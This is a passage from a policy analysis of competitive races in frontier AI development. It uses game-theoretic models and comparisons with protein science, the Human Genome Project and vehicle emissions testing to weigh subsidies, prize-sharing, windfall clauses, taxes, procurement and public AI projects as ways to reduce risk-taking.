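Such a subsidy works by leaving everyone else unable to compete, so it amounts to a publicly funded monopoly. Customers would have less choice and probably pay more, and the company would have a strong incentive to seek favor with the officials who fund it. Developers might race to look like the obvious choice before the government picked one. If a later government halved the subsidy, the remaining amount might fall in the range where subsidies reduce safety. Foreign developers would stay in the race unless the subsidy was large enough to drive them out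 too. A government-run project would avoid giving the advantage to a private company, but it would raise several of the same problems.

With a moderate subsidy, the safer choice of recipient depends on how the developers differ and who can cause a disaster.

| How one developer differs from the other | Safer recipient if either can cause a disaster | Safer recipient if only the winner can |
|---|---|---|
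| It gets more performance from the same computing power | The stronger developer if θ is high, the weaker if θ is low | The stronger developer if θ is above −1 |
| It believes safety is harder to achieve | No general answer | The more worried developer, if their beliefs differ enough |
| It would lose more in a disaster | The other developer if θ is low; otherwise it depends | Similar, with an exception when θ is near zero |

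When θ is high, close competition leads both developers to cut safety. Subsidising the stronger one widens its lead and lets it be more careful. When θ is low, both would invest in safety anyway, and a wider gap mainly pushes the weaker one to cut safety. Even choosing the better recipient may not improve safety. In one illustration, where the stronger developer is twice as productive and a subsidy halves the price of computing, subsidising neither developer is safest at the highest values of θ.

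Funding the developer that would lose most in a disaster can backfire for a related reason. That developer would not have cut safety much anyway, but its unsubsidised rival may now take more risks to keep up. Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving the model for many combinations of values, and did not prove them mathematically.

### Rewards for careful developers

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards with punishments that developers impose on each other in a race between SAFE and UNSAFE developers. A reward, such as shared staff or knowledge, speeds up a SAFE rival. A punishment, such as refusing to collaborate or reporting misconduct, slows down an UNSAFE rival. Each incentive changes the rival's speed by *E* and slows the developer imposing it by *K*.

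As before, an UNSAFE developer moves *s* times as fast as a SAFE one and risks a setback with probability *p*. When the prize is large and close, and both kinds of rival are equally likely, a developer that rewards SAFE rivals does better than an UNSAFE one if

*p* > 1 − (1 + *E* − *K*) ÷ 3*s*.

Rewards help only if they speed up the recipient (*E*) by more than they slow down the giver (*K*). When *s* is 1.5, the threshold is 78 percent without rewards. It falls to 44 percent if *E* is 3 and *K* is 1.5, but stays at 78 percent if *E* and *K* are equal.

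Punishment can work even when it slows the punishing developer as much as the punished one. In a race of 100 steps, a punishment that reduces both developers' speeds by 1 lowers the threshold to about 60 percent. One that stops both developers lowers it to 33 percent, which covers the whole range where developers would be better off if all were SAFE but tend to be UNSAFE. In that range, rewards do better than punishments only if they are large and speed up the recipient much more than they slow the giver.

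Rewards have an advantage over punishments when the risk is low, because they don't suppress risk-taking that benefits the developers, as very effective punishments do. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishments when the danger is clearly high. Their recommendation is based only on the developers' welfare, so counting harm to the public would strengthen the case for punishments.

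Above 78 percent, developers tend to be SAFE without any incentive, so a reward only makes them faster. Even where rewards are useful, few developers in the simulations keep giving them, because a SAFE developer does better by accepting rewards without giving any.

A government could solve that problem by paying for the rewards itself. If it made every SAFE developer 50 percent faster, an UNSAFE rival would no longer have a speed advantage when *s* is 1.5. But SAFE developers would then reach the prize sooner, which is an improvement if the danger comes from skipped precautions but may be a mistake if it comes from capability advancing faster than safety knowledge. Modest cash payments would probably achieve little in this kind of race. Han and colleagues found that their results held even when UNSAFE developers sometimes lost their income from a round, because the prize was worth so much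 more than that income.

### Whether developers spend the gain on speed

Successful safety research may lead developers to take more risk elsewhere, as in Modeling Cooperation's example of a safety breakthrough that leaves AI as risky as before. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests reinforcement learning from human feedback as a possible real case. This method trains a model on people's judgments of its answers and makes it more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models. It is hard to know whether they would otherwise have waited.

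Under Jensen and colleagues' equations, developers can offset part of the benefit of safety research by spending less on safety and more on performance. In the θ = 1 case, the chance of disaster starts at 19 percent. If new research doubled the odds of safety that a given amount of safety work achieves, and developers changed nothing else, the risk would fall to about 10 percent. Instead, for a prize of 100, each developer cuts its safety spending from 6.1 to 4.7 and raises its performance spending from 4.1 to 6.1. The risk falls only to about 14 percent, so developers offset roughly 42 percent of the improvement. In Gan's model, they offset 26 to 34 percent of a gain in the productivity of safety research.

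Developers give back a larger share when the danger of a more powerful system is their main constraint, because better safety methods then remove much of what was limiting performance. In the same calculation, if safety work starts out about 40 percent as productive, developers give back 57 percent of the gain from doubling that productivity.

Developers would offset the whole safety gain from research if they aimed only for a fixed level of safety. A law could accidentally cause this by setting a pass mark that a company does just enough to meet. Better research would then let the company meet the mark with less effort and use the savings to go faster. Regulators could prevent this by raising the standard as methods improve. The offset can even exceed the gain, as when states in Stafford and colleagues' model deploy a technology only because it has become slightly safer.

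Developers give up less of the safety gained from publicly funded research if they are already close to the limit of attainable performance. The research might itself help them raise that limit, but Modeling Cooperation still expects them to give up less than companies far from it. Liability for accidents should also help, since it gives companies more reason to keep the extra safety.

Faster safety research can also make restraint easier to sustain. In the earlier example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint and endless racing were both equilibria at a danger of 0.9. If safety research advanced at three-quarters of the fastest speed of development instead of half, endless racing would no longer be one. But the speed of safety research is fixed in the model, and a race can slow it down. *Against racing to AGI* argues that when new systems arrive twice as fast, researchers have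 half as long to use each one for safety work, and that fierce competition draws people and computing power away from safety.

Governments may want some of the extra development. When it announced its alignment fund, the UK government described lack of trust as one of the largest barriers to AI adoption and said that solving alignment would help Britain stay competitive. Systems that people trust are also worth more to the companies that sell them, which could give developers more to gain from rushing.

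### What governments fund now

Britain's Alignment Project pays for research on keeping AI systems under human control and acting as people intend. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported its launch in July 2025, a week after the White House had called for similar funding. By February 2026 the project had £27 million and had chosen its first 60 grants, according to the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that runs it. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. The project also offers venture capital for companies that work on alignment and, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025), £5 million in cloud computing credits.

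Frontier developers provide part of the Alignment Project's money. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) put OpenAI's contribution at about £5.6 million, and Anthropic is another backer. Each company has some reason to give less than it would like every company to give, because its rivals can also use the results. Public money can fill that gap, but the project's funding may not be steady. Capacity expected a second round of grants in 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later called a similar programme that year unlikely, though the institute planned other academic grants.

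Much larger sums go to public computing for general research. California Compute, a coalition that supports a public computing cluster in California, lists several programmes:

| Programme | Size | Intended users |
|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource pilot | About 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent | American researchers |
| Empire AI, New York | $400 million | A group of universities |
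| UK AI Research Resource | £300 million | Researchers based in Britain |
| EuroHPC, European Union | €7 billion for 2021–2027 | Researchers, free of charge |

California's computing cluster, CalCompute, is only a plan. According to the California Legislature's analysis, SB 53 calls for a consortium to design it, preferably within the University of California, but only once the legislature appropriates money. California Compute reported in 2026 that the legislature had not yet done so.

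These programmes are small next to frontier development. A developer that spent $10 billion a year on computing and put 5 percent of it into safety would spend $500 million on safety, about 14 times the Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million). The project's £5 million in credits would rent about 380 advanced chips for a year at $2 an hour each. The American pilot has 5,000 chips, while xAI's Colossus data centre had about 100,000 H100s when it opened in 2024.

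Academic grants can still matter at this scale, because a good safety method may cost little to discover and every developer can then use it. Paying developers to hold back would take far more money. If winning the race were worth $100 billion, each company in the two-developer example would have to be paid more than $22 billion. Public computing at its present scale is unlikely to create a new frontier rival, so it probably does little to intensify or ease the race.

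The public programmes mainly support researchers, and none appears to require a frontier developer to meet a safety condition in return for support. The Alignment Project's grants restrict what researchers study but don't bind the companies that help fund them. The CalCompute law, as reproduced by CounselStack, gives the cluster the purpose of advancing AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", but sets no test for users. According to California Compute's *Coalition Research*, the consortium's report, due on 1 January 2027, must recommend how the state should choose users and on what terms. California could still reserve part of the cluster for safety research or require companies that use it to publish their safety results.

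## Public AI projects, government purchasing and shared prizes

Grants and cheap computing mostly change the cost of being careful. Governments can also change what developers stand to win. They can share out the gains, tax them, buy AI systems on certain terms, or build AI themselves.

### Dividing the prize

In the two-developer example, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. Suppose instead that the winner keeps 58 and gives the loser 42, unless an accident has destroyed the prize.

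| Expected payoffs (A, B) | B is Careful | B is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is Careful | 50, 50 | 40.7, 49.3 |
| A is Fast | 49.3, 40.7 | 40, 40 |

Going Fast now lowers a developer's expected payoff by 0.7 whatever its rival does, so both choose Careful and the accident risk falls from 20 percent to zero. A Fast developer still beats a Careful one 80 percent of the time, but winning is worth only 16 more than losing, which isn't enough to justify the added risk of ending up with nothing.

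If the winner gets *W* and the loser gets *L*, the gain from going Fast is

0.9 × (0.8*W* + 0.2*L*) − ½(*W* + *L*) = 0.22*W* − 0.32*L*.

This is negative when the winner receives less than about 59 percent of the prize. Splitting the prize equally between winner and loser would therefore remove the temptation entirely, whereas halving the total prize only halved the temptation.

The developers must also expect the winner to pay. With a 58 to 42 split, they go back to being Fast if they think the chance of payment is below 97 percent. An equal split works down to about 81 percent. A government could pay the loser itself, but if the winner still kept 100, the loser would have to receive about 69. Paying both developers to be careful would cost less, slightly over 44.

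### When companies would sign a windfall clause

Companies that promised to share profits with each other could face antitrust objections. Under a windfall clause, they would instead promise to give much of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack, in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add this pledge to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*. The pledge takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so no company gives up profits alone.

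If the companies pledge the whole prize, winning is no better than losing, and they all choose full safety. Each company's payoff is then the value it places on the donations, and it should sign if that exceeds its expected payoff from racing. The table applies the model's formulas to the earlier case of *µ* = 2, where companies learn each other's capabilities only after they sign.

| Companies | Enmity | Probability of disaster without a pledge | Lowest value of a donated dollar at which companies sign |
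|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 23% | 58 cents |
| 2 | 1 | 42% | 29 cents |
| 5 | 0.5 | 45% | 33 cents |
| 5 | 1 | 67% | 7 cents |

Companies are most willing to sign when the race is most dangerous, because they expect little from racing. But 58 cents is a lot for a company that answers to shareholders to value a donated dollar at, and a company that placed no value on the donations would never sign. In the two-developer example, if both developers valued a donated dollar at 50 cents, they would have to pledge about 81 percent of the prize before Careful became the better choice.

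A smaller pledge can be enough once companies know who is ahead. Suppose the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.6 without being overtaken, and values a donated dollar at 60 cents. A pledge of 53 percent lowers the stakes enough for the leader to choose full safety, and raises its expected payoff from 0.60 to 0.79.

Bova and colleagues conclude that companies that sign early will rarely want to withdraw later, but their own payoff formula gives reason to doubt this for strong pledges. With two companies and enmity of 0.5, the leader is far enough ahead to choose full safety anyway in 56 percent of races, and in those races the pledge only costs it money. A leader that had pledged everything and valued a donated dollar at 60 cents would be better off without the pledge in 72 percent of races. The pledge would therefore need to be a binding contract, and even that might fail, since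 a company with a large enough windfall could gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings.

### Taxing the winner or adding a prize

Two economists have modelled the race for AGI as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays to compete whether or not it wins. If a team spends *x* and its rival spends *y*, the team's chance of winning is

*a* × *x* ÷ (*b* + *x* + *y*).

Here *a* is the highest chance of success that the team's technology allows, and *b* measures how hard the research is. Each team tries to maximize its chance of winning without expecting to lose money. If the prize is worth 100, a team competing alone will spend at most 100*a* − *b*.

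For example, let *b* be 10, and let *a* be 40 percent for a strong team and 30 percent for a weak one. The strong team spends up to its limit of 30 and has a 30 percent chance of success. The weak team's limit is 20, and it would lose money against a rival spending 30, so it stays out. The economists conclude that an AGI race will never have many serious competitors.

That conclusion depends on the strong team spending until it expects no profit. If it maximised profit instead, it would spend only 10 when alone, and the weak team would find it worthwhile to enter. The strong team would then spend 7.5 and the weak team 12.5. Companies with investors probably care about profit, so weaker rivals may enter more often than the main result implies.

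The economists then add a government prize of 20 for an advanced system that falls short of AGI. If the strong team has at best a 50 percent chance of earning that prize alone, its spending limit rises from 30 to 40, and its chance of reaching AGI rises from 30 to 32 percent. The team invests more because the prize reduces its risk of getting nothing.

This result is awkward for a policy meant to make the race safer. The economists acknowledge that an intermediate prize makes AGI more likely and public control more urgent. They recommend it anyway, partly because they expect higher spending to reduce the number of teams that can afford to compete. In this example only one team was already competing, so the extra prize just makes it spend more. The model also doesn't let teams choose their safety effort separately, so it can't show that the extra money would make AGI safer. A divided prize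 works differently because the loser's share comes out of the winner's.

A tax on the winner, by contrast, reduces spending. At a rate of 50 percent, the strong team spends 10 instead of 30, and its chance of success falls from 30 to 20 percent. At 75 percent, nobody competes. The economists suggest charging a lower rate for safer AGI, which would reward caution as well as discourage the race. In the two-developer example, a tax of more than 55 percent of the prize, paid only by a Fast winner, would make Careful the better choice whatever the rival did.

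A government would have to assess safety well enough to set the rate, and if the AGI caused a catastrophe, it might be too late to collect. Companies could also move to a country with a lower rate. The economists think global coordination will eventually be necessary but is less urgent while a few countries do most of the advanced research.

### Buying safer systems

The economists' other main recommendation is public procurement. A government that commissions an AI system can require certain safety features and have companies work together on it. European "innovation partnerships" already allow this for other technologies. The economists argue that, ideally, a coalition of governments would lead the development of AGI.

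Whether a government contract eases the race depends on which developers can win the contract. In the two-developer example, a contract that adds 50 to the winner's prize gives each developer more reason to go Fast. If the government instead split the same 50 between the two developers on condition that both were Careful, a developer that went Fast would gain 22 but lose its 25 share, so both would be Careful. Unlike a plain subsidy, the contract also gives the government something it can use.

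Actual contracts are much smaller. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for national security. Spreading the work over four suppliers avoids creating a single prize. But if winning the AI race were worth $100 billion, each contract would be less than a hundredth of the amount needed to offset the temptation in the example.

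Some American purchasing rules require evidence of safety. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test AI and assess its likely effects before using it for high-impact purposes, such as decisions that affect people's rights. The guidance offered suppliers no prize or dedicated fund. It gives them a reason to document how a product performs in a particular job, but little reason to slow the training of their next model.

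### A cautious public competitor

Supporters of public AI projects argue that a project without a profit motive would reduce the pressure on private companies to rush. If it shared what it built, those companies would lose less when it beat them. Opponents see a public project as another competitor.

Both can be right. Suppose a public project joins the two-developer example. Each competitor scores 1 if it is Careful and 4 if it is Fast, and its chance of winning is its share of the total score, so the two private developers have the same odds against each other as before. The public project is always Careful, but a large budget can raise its score from 1 to 4. If it shares its success, each private developer gets half the prize when the project wins.

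| Public project | Gain from going Fast if the other private developer is Careful | Gain if the other is Fast | Project's chance of winning if both private developers are Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 22 | – |
| Small, keeps what it wins | 27 | 21 | 11% |
| Small, shares what it wins | 17.5 | 17.5 | 11% |
| Large, shares what it wins | 10 | 10 | 33% |

A project that shares its winnings reduces competitive pressure, and the reduction is larger when the project is more likely to win. A cautious project that keeps its winnings can increase the pressure. Private developers still choose Fast in every row, though, so the accident risk stays at 20 percent. Careful would become their better choice only if the project had more than a 73 percent chance of beating them when both chose Fast.

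Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project entering AI development can make society better off in some conditions. UChicago Harris explains that a project that puts safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private developers to be more careful. In the example, speed was all or nothing, so even a large project could not change what the private developers did. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms can slow down partially, and they tend to do so when a competitor's caution is believable.

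The project therefore has to be credible. Companies won't relax in response to a promise the next government could reverse, so a law that fixes the project's mandate would be more convincing than a minister's speech.

A public project also has to stay cautious when it is behind, which may be harder for a government than for a company. Voters and officials might regard a slow national project as a failure and demand that it catch up. If the project went Fast in the example, the accident risk would rise from 20 to 30 percent. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that is behind and strongly dislikes losing may likewise gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand.

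Finally, private firms have to respond by becoming more careful, and they may not. In Gan's main case, two laboratories competing alone put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research. When they compete with a third laboratory that does almost no capability research, they put in 35 percent, though part of the increase comes from how the model divides the danger among laboratories. Turning an existing competitor into a cautious public project may therefore be safer than adding a new one.

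### Projects in Europe and Switzerland

The best-known proposal is modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries fund jointly. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* reports her remark and argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what Europe needs.

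| Project | Budget | Scale | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI (proposal) | €35 billion over three years | A large research institution with computing power to match the leaders | Make trustworthy AI possible through several lines of research |
| RAISE, European Union | €107 million | A virtual institute linking existing researchers | Advance science with AI |
| Frontier AI Grand Challenge, European Union | Large-scale time on public supercomputers | One winning project, with a model of at least 400 billion parameters | Give Europe its own frontier model |
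| Apertus, Switzerland | About 20 million Swiss francs for the wider research programme, plus supercomputer time | A model with 70 billion parameters and a smaller version | Provide an open, multilingual model |

The €35 billion plan comes from the think tank Centre for Future Generations. Its *CERN for AI* argues that neither foreign companies nor regulation alone can be relied on to make frontier AI safe, and presents the project as a way to make Europe more competitive. With an annual budget of almost €12 billion, the institution would be a serious competitor, and its safety and competitiveness aims could conflict if it fell behind.

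RAISE, which is unrelated to New York's law of the same name, has about 0.3 percent of that budget. CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research* describes it as a distributed network. According to ERA Portal Austria (2025), the Commission plans to expand RAISE in the next budget cycle and to double its main research programme's yearly spending on AI to more than €3 billion. Max Reddel, director of advanced AI at the Centre for Future Generations, criticises the strategy in the think tank's *The RAISE trilemma* for trying to do too many things at once. He wants Europe to choose between giving academics computing power, funding risky innovation and building a real frontier laboratory.

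The academic work that RAISE supports is unlikely to worry OpenAI or Google, but the Grand Challenge comes closer to creating a new competitor. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) says the challenge will fund one project to train a frontier model, and Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026) says the models should outperform the best in the world. A developer chosen to catch up with the leaders has little reason to be cautious while it is behind.

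UChicago Harris wrote in June 2026 that Switzerland was advancing something similar to a safety-first public project. The country's best-known public model is Apertus, which two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. They also published its training data and methods so that anyone can inspect or reuse their work, which fits the idea of sharing what a public project builds. But Apertus is far behind the frontier, and its purpose is openness more than safety, so it doesn't show whether a cautious public project would slow private developers.

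### Moving the race from companies to states

The most serious objection to a large national project is that it may replace a race between companies with one between governments. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts that the US government will take charge of AI development, the leading laboratories will "voluntarily" merge, and Congress will spend trillions on chips and power. He argues that private companies can't protect the technology from foreign spies.

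*Racing to the Precipice* helps show how a merger might affect risk. With five companies, an enmity of 0.5, public knowledge of capabilities and *µ* = 2, the probability of disaster is 45 percent. If governments merged the five into two national projects and enmity stayed the same, it would fall to 23 percent. But rival states may dislike losing to each other much more than companies do, and if enmity doubled to 1, the probability would be 42 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a race with fewer competitors is safer when total resources stay the same. But in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, an earlier model that Polborn built alone, any competitor can cause a catastrophe, and going from five competitors to two makes a catastrophe more likely even without more enmity.

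*Should there be just one western AGI project?* also reaches an uncertain conclusion. A single project would end racing between Western developers, but the United States might speed up or slow down, and China might speed up in response.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop in which six professional forecasters and five policy experts estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI that makes AI research ten times faster. Their central estimate was 34 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 11 to 61 percent.

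### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a national race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly every cognitive task) would defeat its own purpose. They accept two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that well-informed states act mainly to survive. They argue that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

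If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival might attack the data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. A project that large would be difficult to keep secret, and the leader could lose its advantage if spies got through. The rival might not attack if it expected to win the race, but then the race would be close and leave little time for safety.

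A state that won the AI race could still lose control of the technology, which would be especially dangerous if the system could overpower every army. Gaining a decisive advantage probably requires progress too fast for rivals to catch up, and such fast progress leaves less time to develop methods of control. Even if those methods worked, the few people in charge of the system might become powerful enough to overthrow their own democracy.

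Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, it should hold back too when 10*p* is greater than 2*p* + (1 − *p*). This is true when *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11 percent. This low threshold supports their claim that inspections needn't be perfect.

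The low threshold comes from the payoffs, which are illustrative. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to be at least 50 percent confident that the other would show restraint. If racing alone were worth 12, no amount of trust would be enough.

Their inspection argument also depends on inspectors being able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI. They think huge data centres would reveal such a project, but accept that control would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) summarises papers by more doubtful authors, who consider traditional arms control poorly suited to AGI. A company can use the same model to serve customers and to help build its successor, so commercial work may be hard to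 distinguish from a dangerous project.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, offer a partial reply. Their preprint has two states choose between pausing and racing, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing. A trust dilemma is only one of four possible outcomes:

- Both states pause, because they consider a catastrophe so terrible that racing isn't worthwhile.
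- Both race, which is most likely when they are almost level.
- Each prefers to pause if the other does, as in the trust dilemma.
- The leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

A simplified calculation shows what separates the second outcome from the third. Suppose that, for each state, a safe victory is worth 1, defeat is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. If two evenly matched states both pause, each has an equal chance of winning later and so expects 0.5. If one races alone, is sure to come first and has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, it expects 0.85 − 0.15*C*. Racing alone is therefore better unless *C* is greater than about 2.3. A state for which *C* is 2 will race even if it fully trusts its rival to pause.

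Much of the disagreement is about what states want. Katzke and Futerman assume they mainly want to survive, so a state that is safe under mutual restraint gains nothing by winning. Roussel and colleagues assume that states value victory in itself and that a pause only delays the contest. This seems closer to how politicians talk about AI. However, Roussel and colleagues also expect more governments to favour a pause as fear of losing control grows. RAND's two-state model likewise allows for both a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game.

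Another reply rejects the military assumption. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. If he is right, a rival would have less reason to attack a national project, but the government would also have less reason to start one. States might still compete for a gradual economic lead, and much of *The Manhattan Trap* doesn't apply to that kind of competition.

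Finally, some governments may not be racing yet. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, which opposes a pause by one country, points to the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion as it works towards superintelligence. The plan is evidence of a strong Chinese competitor, but not of a government crash programme. An American project on the scale Aschenbrenner describes would give Beijing a much stronger reason to start one.

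## What other industries show about standards, public funding and haste

Most measures proposed for frontier AI are too new to have shown results, but other fields have used similar ones for decades. Protein research and vehicle inspection provide enough data to estimate how competition affects quality. The sequencing of the human genome, the chemical industry's code of conduct and the Boeing 737 MAX show how particular arrangements worked under pressure.

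### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The archive uses software to check how well each structure fits the experimental data, so researchers can't exaggerate a structure's quality.

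Hill and Stein estimated how promising each protein looked before anyone had solved it, predicting its citations from facts such as the organism it came from and how many papers had already discussed it. Teams working on proteins at the 90th percentile of promise were 60 percent more likely to be racing another team than those working on proteins at the 10th. They also finished about two and a half months sooner, and their structures scored 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure down to about the 24th percentile.

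Promising proteins might be harder to solve. Accounting for the size of each protein reduced the quality gap by only a tenth, but size may not capture everything that makes a protein difficult. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural genomics consortia, publicly funded groups that work on similar proteins but have less reason to race. Their mission is to solve a wide variety of proteins and release the results. They publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other laboratories.

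If difficulty explained the lower quality of work on promising proteins, the consortia's work should get worse on those proteins by as much as everyone else's. The table shows how much Hill and Stein's estimates imply quality changes as a protein's promise rises from the 10th percentile to the 90th.

| | Publicly funded consortia | Other laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Change in quality, in standard deviations | −0.26 | −0.65 |
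| Change in time spent on the structure | About 2 months longer | About 2.5 months shorter |

Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two groups, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. They consider this estimate cautious because the consortia publish some papers and may race a little themselves. The two groups produced work of similar quality on unpromising proteins, where few teams compete.

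The comparison assumes that hidden difficulty rises with a protein's promise by the same amount in both groups. That could be wrong, because the consortia choose their own targets and their proteins are smaller on average. If they took on promising proteins only when those looked easy, the quality of their work would stay high for reasons unrelated to competition.

Two other tests support this finding. Scientists race to solve the structures of human proteins more often than those of other species, probably because human proteins have medical uses. The human structures are about 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality, even though they are slightly simpler. Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly varied the chance that a rival team was working on it. Those told that a rival was very likely said they would finish in 11 months instead of 17, but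 they planned only 3.4 percent fewer quality checks. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers found similar effects in most other fields. Only about a tenth of the scientists contacted replied, and people may overstate how careful they would be.

University laboratories rushed even though they, like the consortia, depend heavily on public grants, so the result doesn't show that public money reduces haste. The consortia differed from them in what their scientists had to achieve to succeed. This suggests that a grant for AI safety or computing will do little to reduce haste if its recipients still gain by being first. The consortia were also faster, typically spending about a year less on each structure, partly because they seldom wrote a paper to go with it.

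Hill and Stein compared the two groups but did not measure how university laboratories reacted when a consortium entered their area. Their study therefore supports the claim that a public AI project could itself be careful, but not that it would make private developers more careful.

Winning these races brings a surprisingly small advantage. Losing teams get 21 percent fewer citations, according to Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, and the 2023 draft stresses that the contests are not winner-take-all. If citations were the whole prize, the winner would get about 56 percent and the loser 44. In the two-developer example, an equally even split removed the temptation to be Fast because an accident destroyed the prize. But a poor protein structure still earns its citations, so scientists have a reason to hurry whenever the winner gets anything extra.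 Sharing the gains from AI may likewise do little to reduce carelessness that never hurts the careless developer.

Structural biologists once had their own rule against racing. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually let that team work out the structure. The rule broke down as the field grew and proteins with unsolved structures became scarce. Some journals have since tried to reduce the advantage of publishing first by promising to treat the second paper on a finding like the first.

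### A public project with a private rival

The Human Genome Project shows how competition can affect a public project. Governments and charities began it in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005 for about $3 billion. In May 1998, the biologist Craig Venter announced a private venture, soon named Celera, that would sequence the genome in three years for about a tenth of the cost.

The public project sped up. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that paid for part of the work, doubled its funding within days. That autumn the project's leaders set an earlier completion date of 2003 and promised a rough draft by the end of 2001. A few months later they moved the draft's deadline up to the spring of 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000 and published them in February 2001.

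Competition was probably only one cause, since both sides also bought the much faster sequencing machines that came onto the market in the same period. But the timing of the announcements and the decision to release a draft before the finished sequence are hard to explain without competition from Celera.

The public draft left out about a tenth of the part of the genome that contains most genes and had around 150,000 gaps. By 2004 the project had reduced these to 341. As with proteins, better work followed the hurried work. This order was reasonable here because researchers could use a rough draft immediately and an incomplete sequence harmed nobody. The public project also had the money and mandate to continue after the race ended, when Celera had much less reason to.

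Public funding did not reduce the competitive pressure in this race. The project had no shareholders, but its leaders cared about credit, and they feared that a company would control access to the genome. The case supports the worry that a public AI project would find it hard to stay cautious if it fell behind.

The Human Genome Project made winning the sequencing race less valuable. It posted new sequence online within about a day, so Celera, which planned to sell access to its own data, soon had to compete with a free alternative. By 2002 the company was turning to drug development. The free data didn't slow Celera down before then, and may have helped it, because Celera used the public sequence in its own assembly.

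Sharing gene sequences had benefits apart from its effect on the race. In 2013 the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that were public from the start with genes that Celera sequenced first and restricted access to for up to two years. She found 20 to 30 percent less later research and product development on Celera's genes. Publishing AI capability findings as freely would carry a greater risk of misuse than publishing gene sequences did.

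### Testers who depend on the people they test

In New York, car owners choose which private garage tests their car's emissions. The state fixes the price of the test, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by testing leniently, which is illegal. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed all 28 million computer-based tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. A garage that failed a car was 11 percent less likely to see its owner the following year, and it risked losing repair business worth far more than the test fee.

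On average, 93 percent of cars passed. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after accounting for the neighbourhood and the car's age, mileage, make and model. That is roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise fail. The first nearby competitor had about three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising up to the fifth or sixth competitor.

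Garages in crowded areas might differ in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues ran several checks. Pass rates didn't rise with the number of other garages nearby at 442 garages that test only their owner's vehicles, such as those of police departments and utilities, and so have no customers to lose. Pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners rarely shop around, didn't rise with competition either. Garages that had opened within the past year responded about four times as strongly to competition as established ones, presumably because they were still trying to win customers.

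The most useful evidence for AI policy comes from a change that made the test harder to cheat. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the car's stored error codes, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the car's computer has finished checking itself. Cars built in 2000 or earlier could pass with two indicators unset, while newer cars could have only one. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.25 points for the older cars but had almost no effect for the newer ones. The garages, customers and incentives were the same for both groups, so the stricter limit removed most of the effect of competition.

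Competition explains only some of the leniency. Earlier studies, mostly of older tests that measured exhaust at the tailpipe, estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. Even a garage with no competitors nearby has some reason to please its customers. The threat of punishment did not prevent leniency either. In 2010, New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

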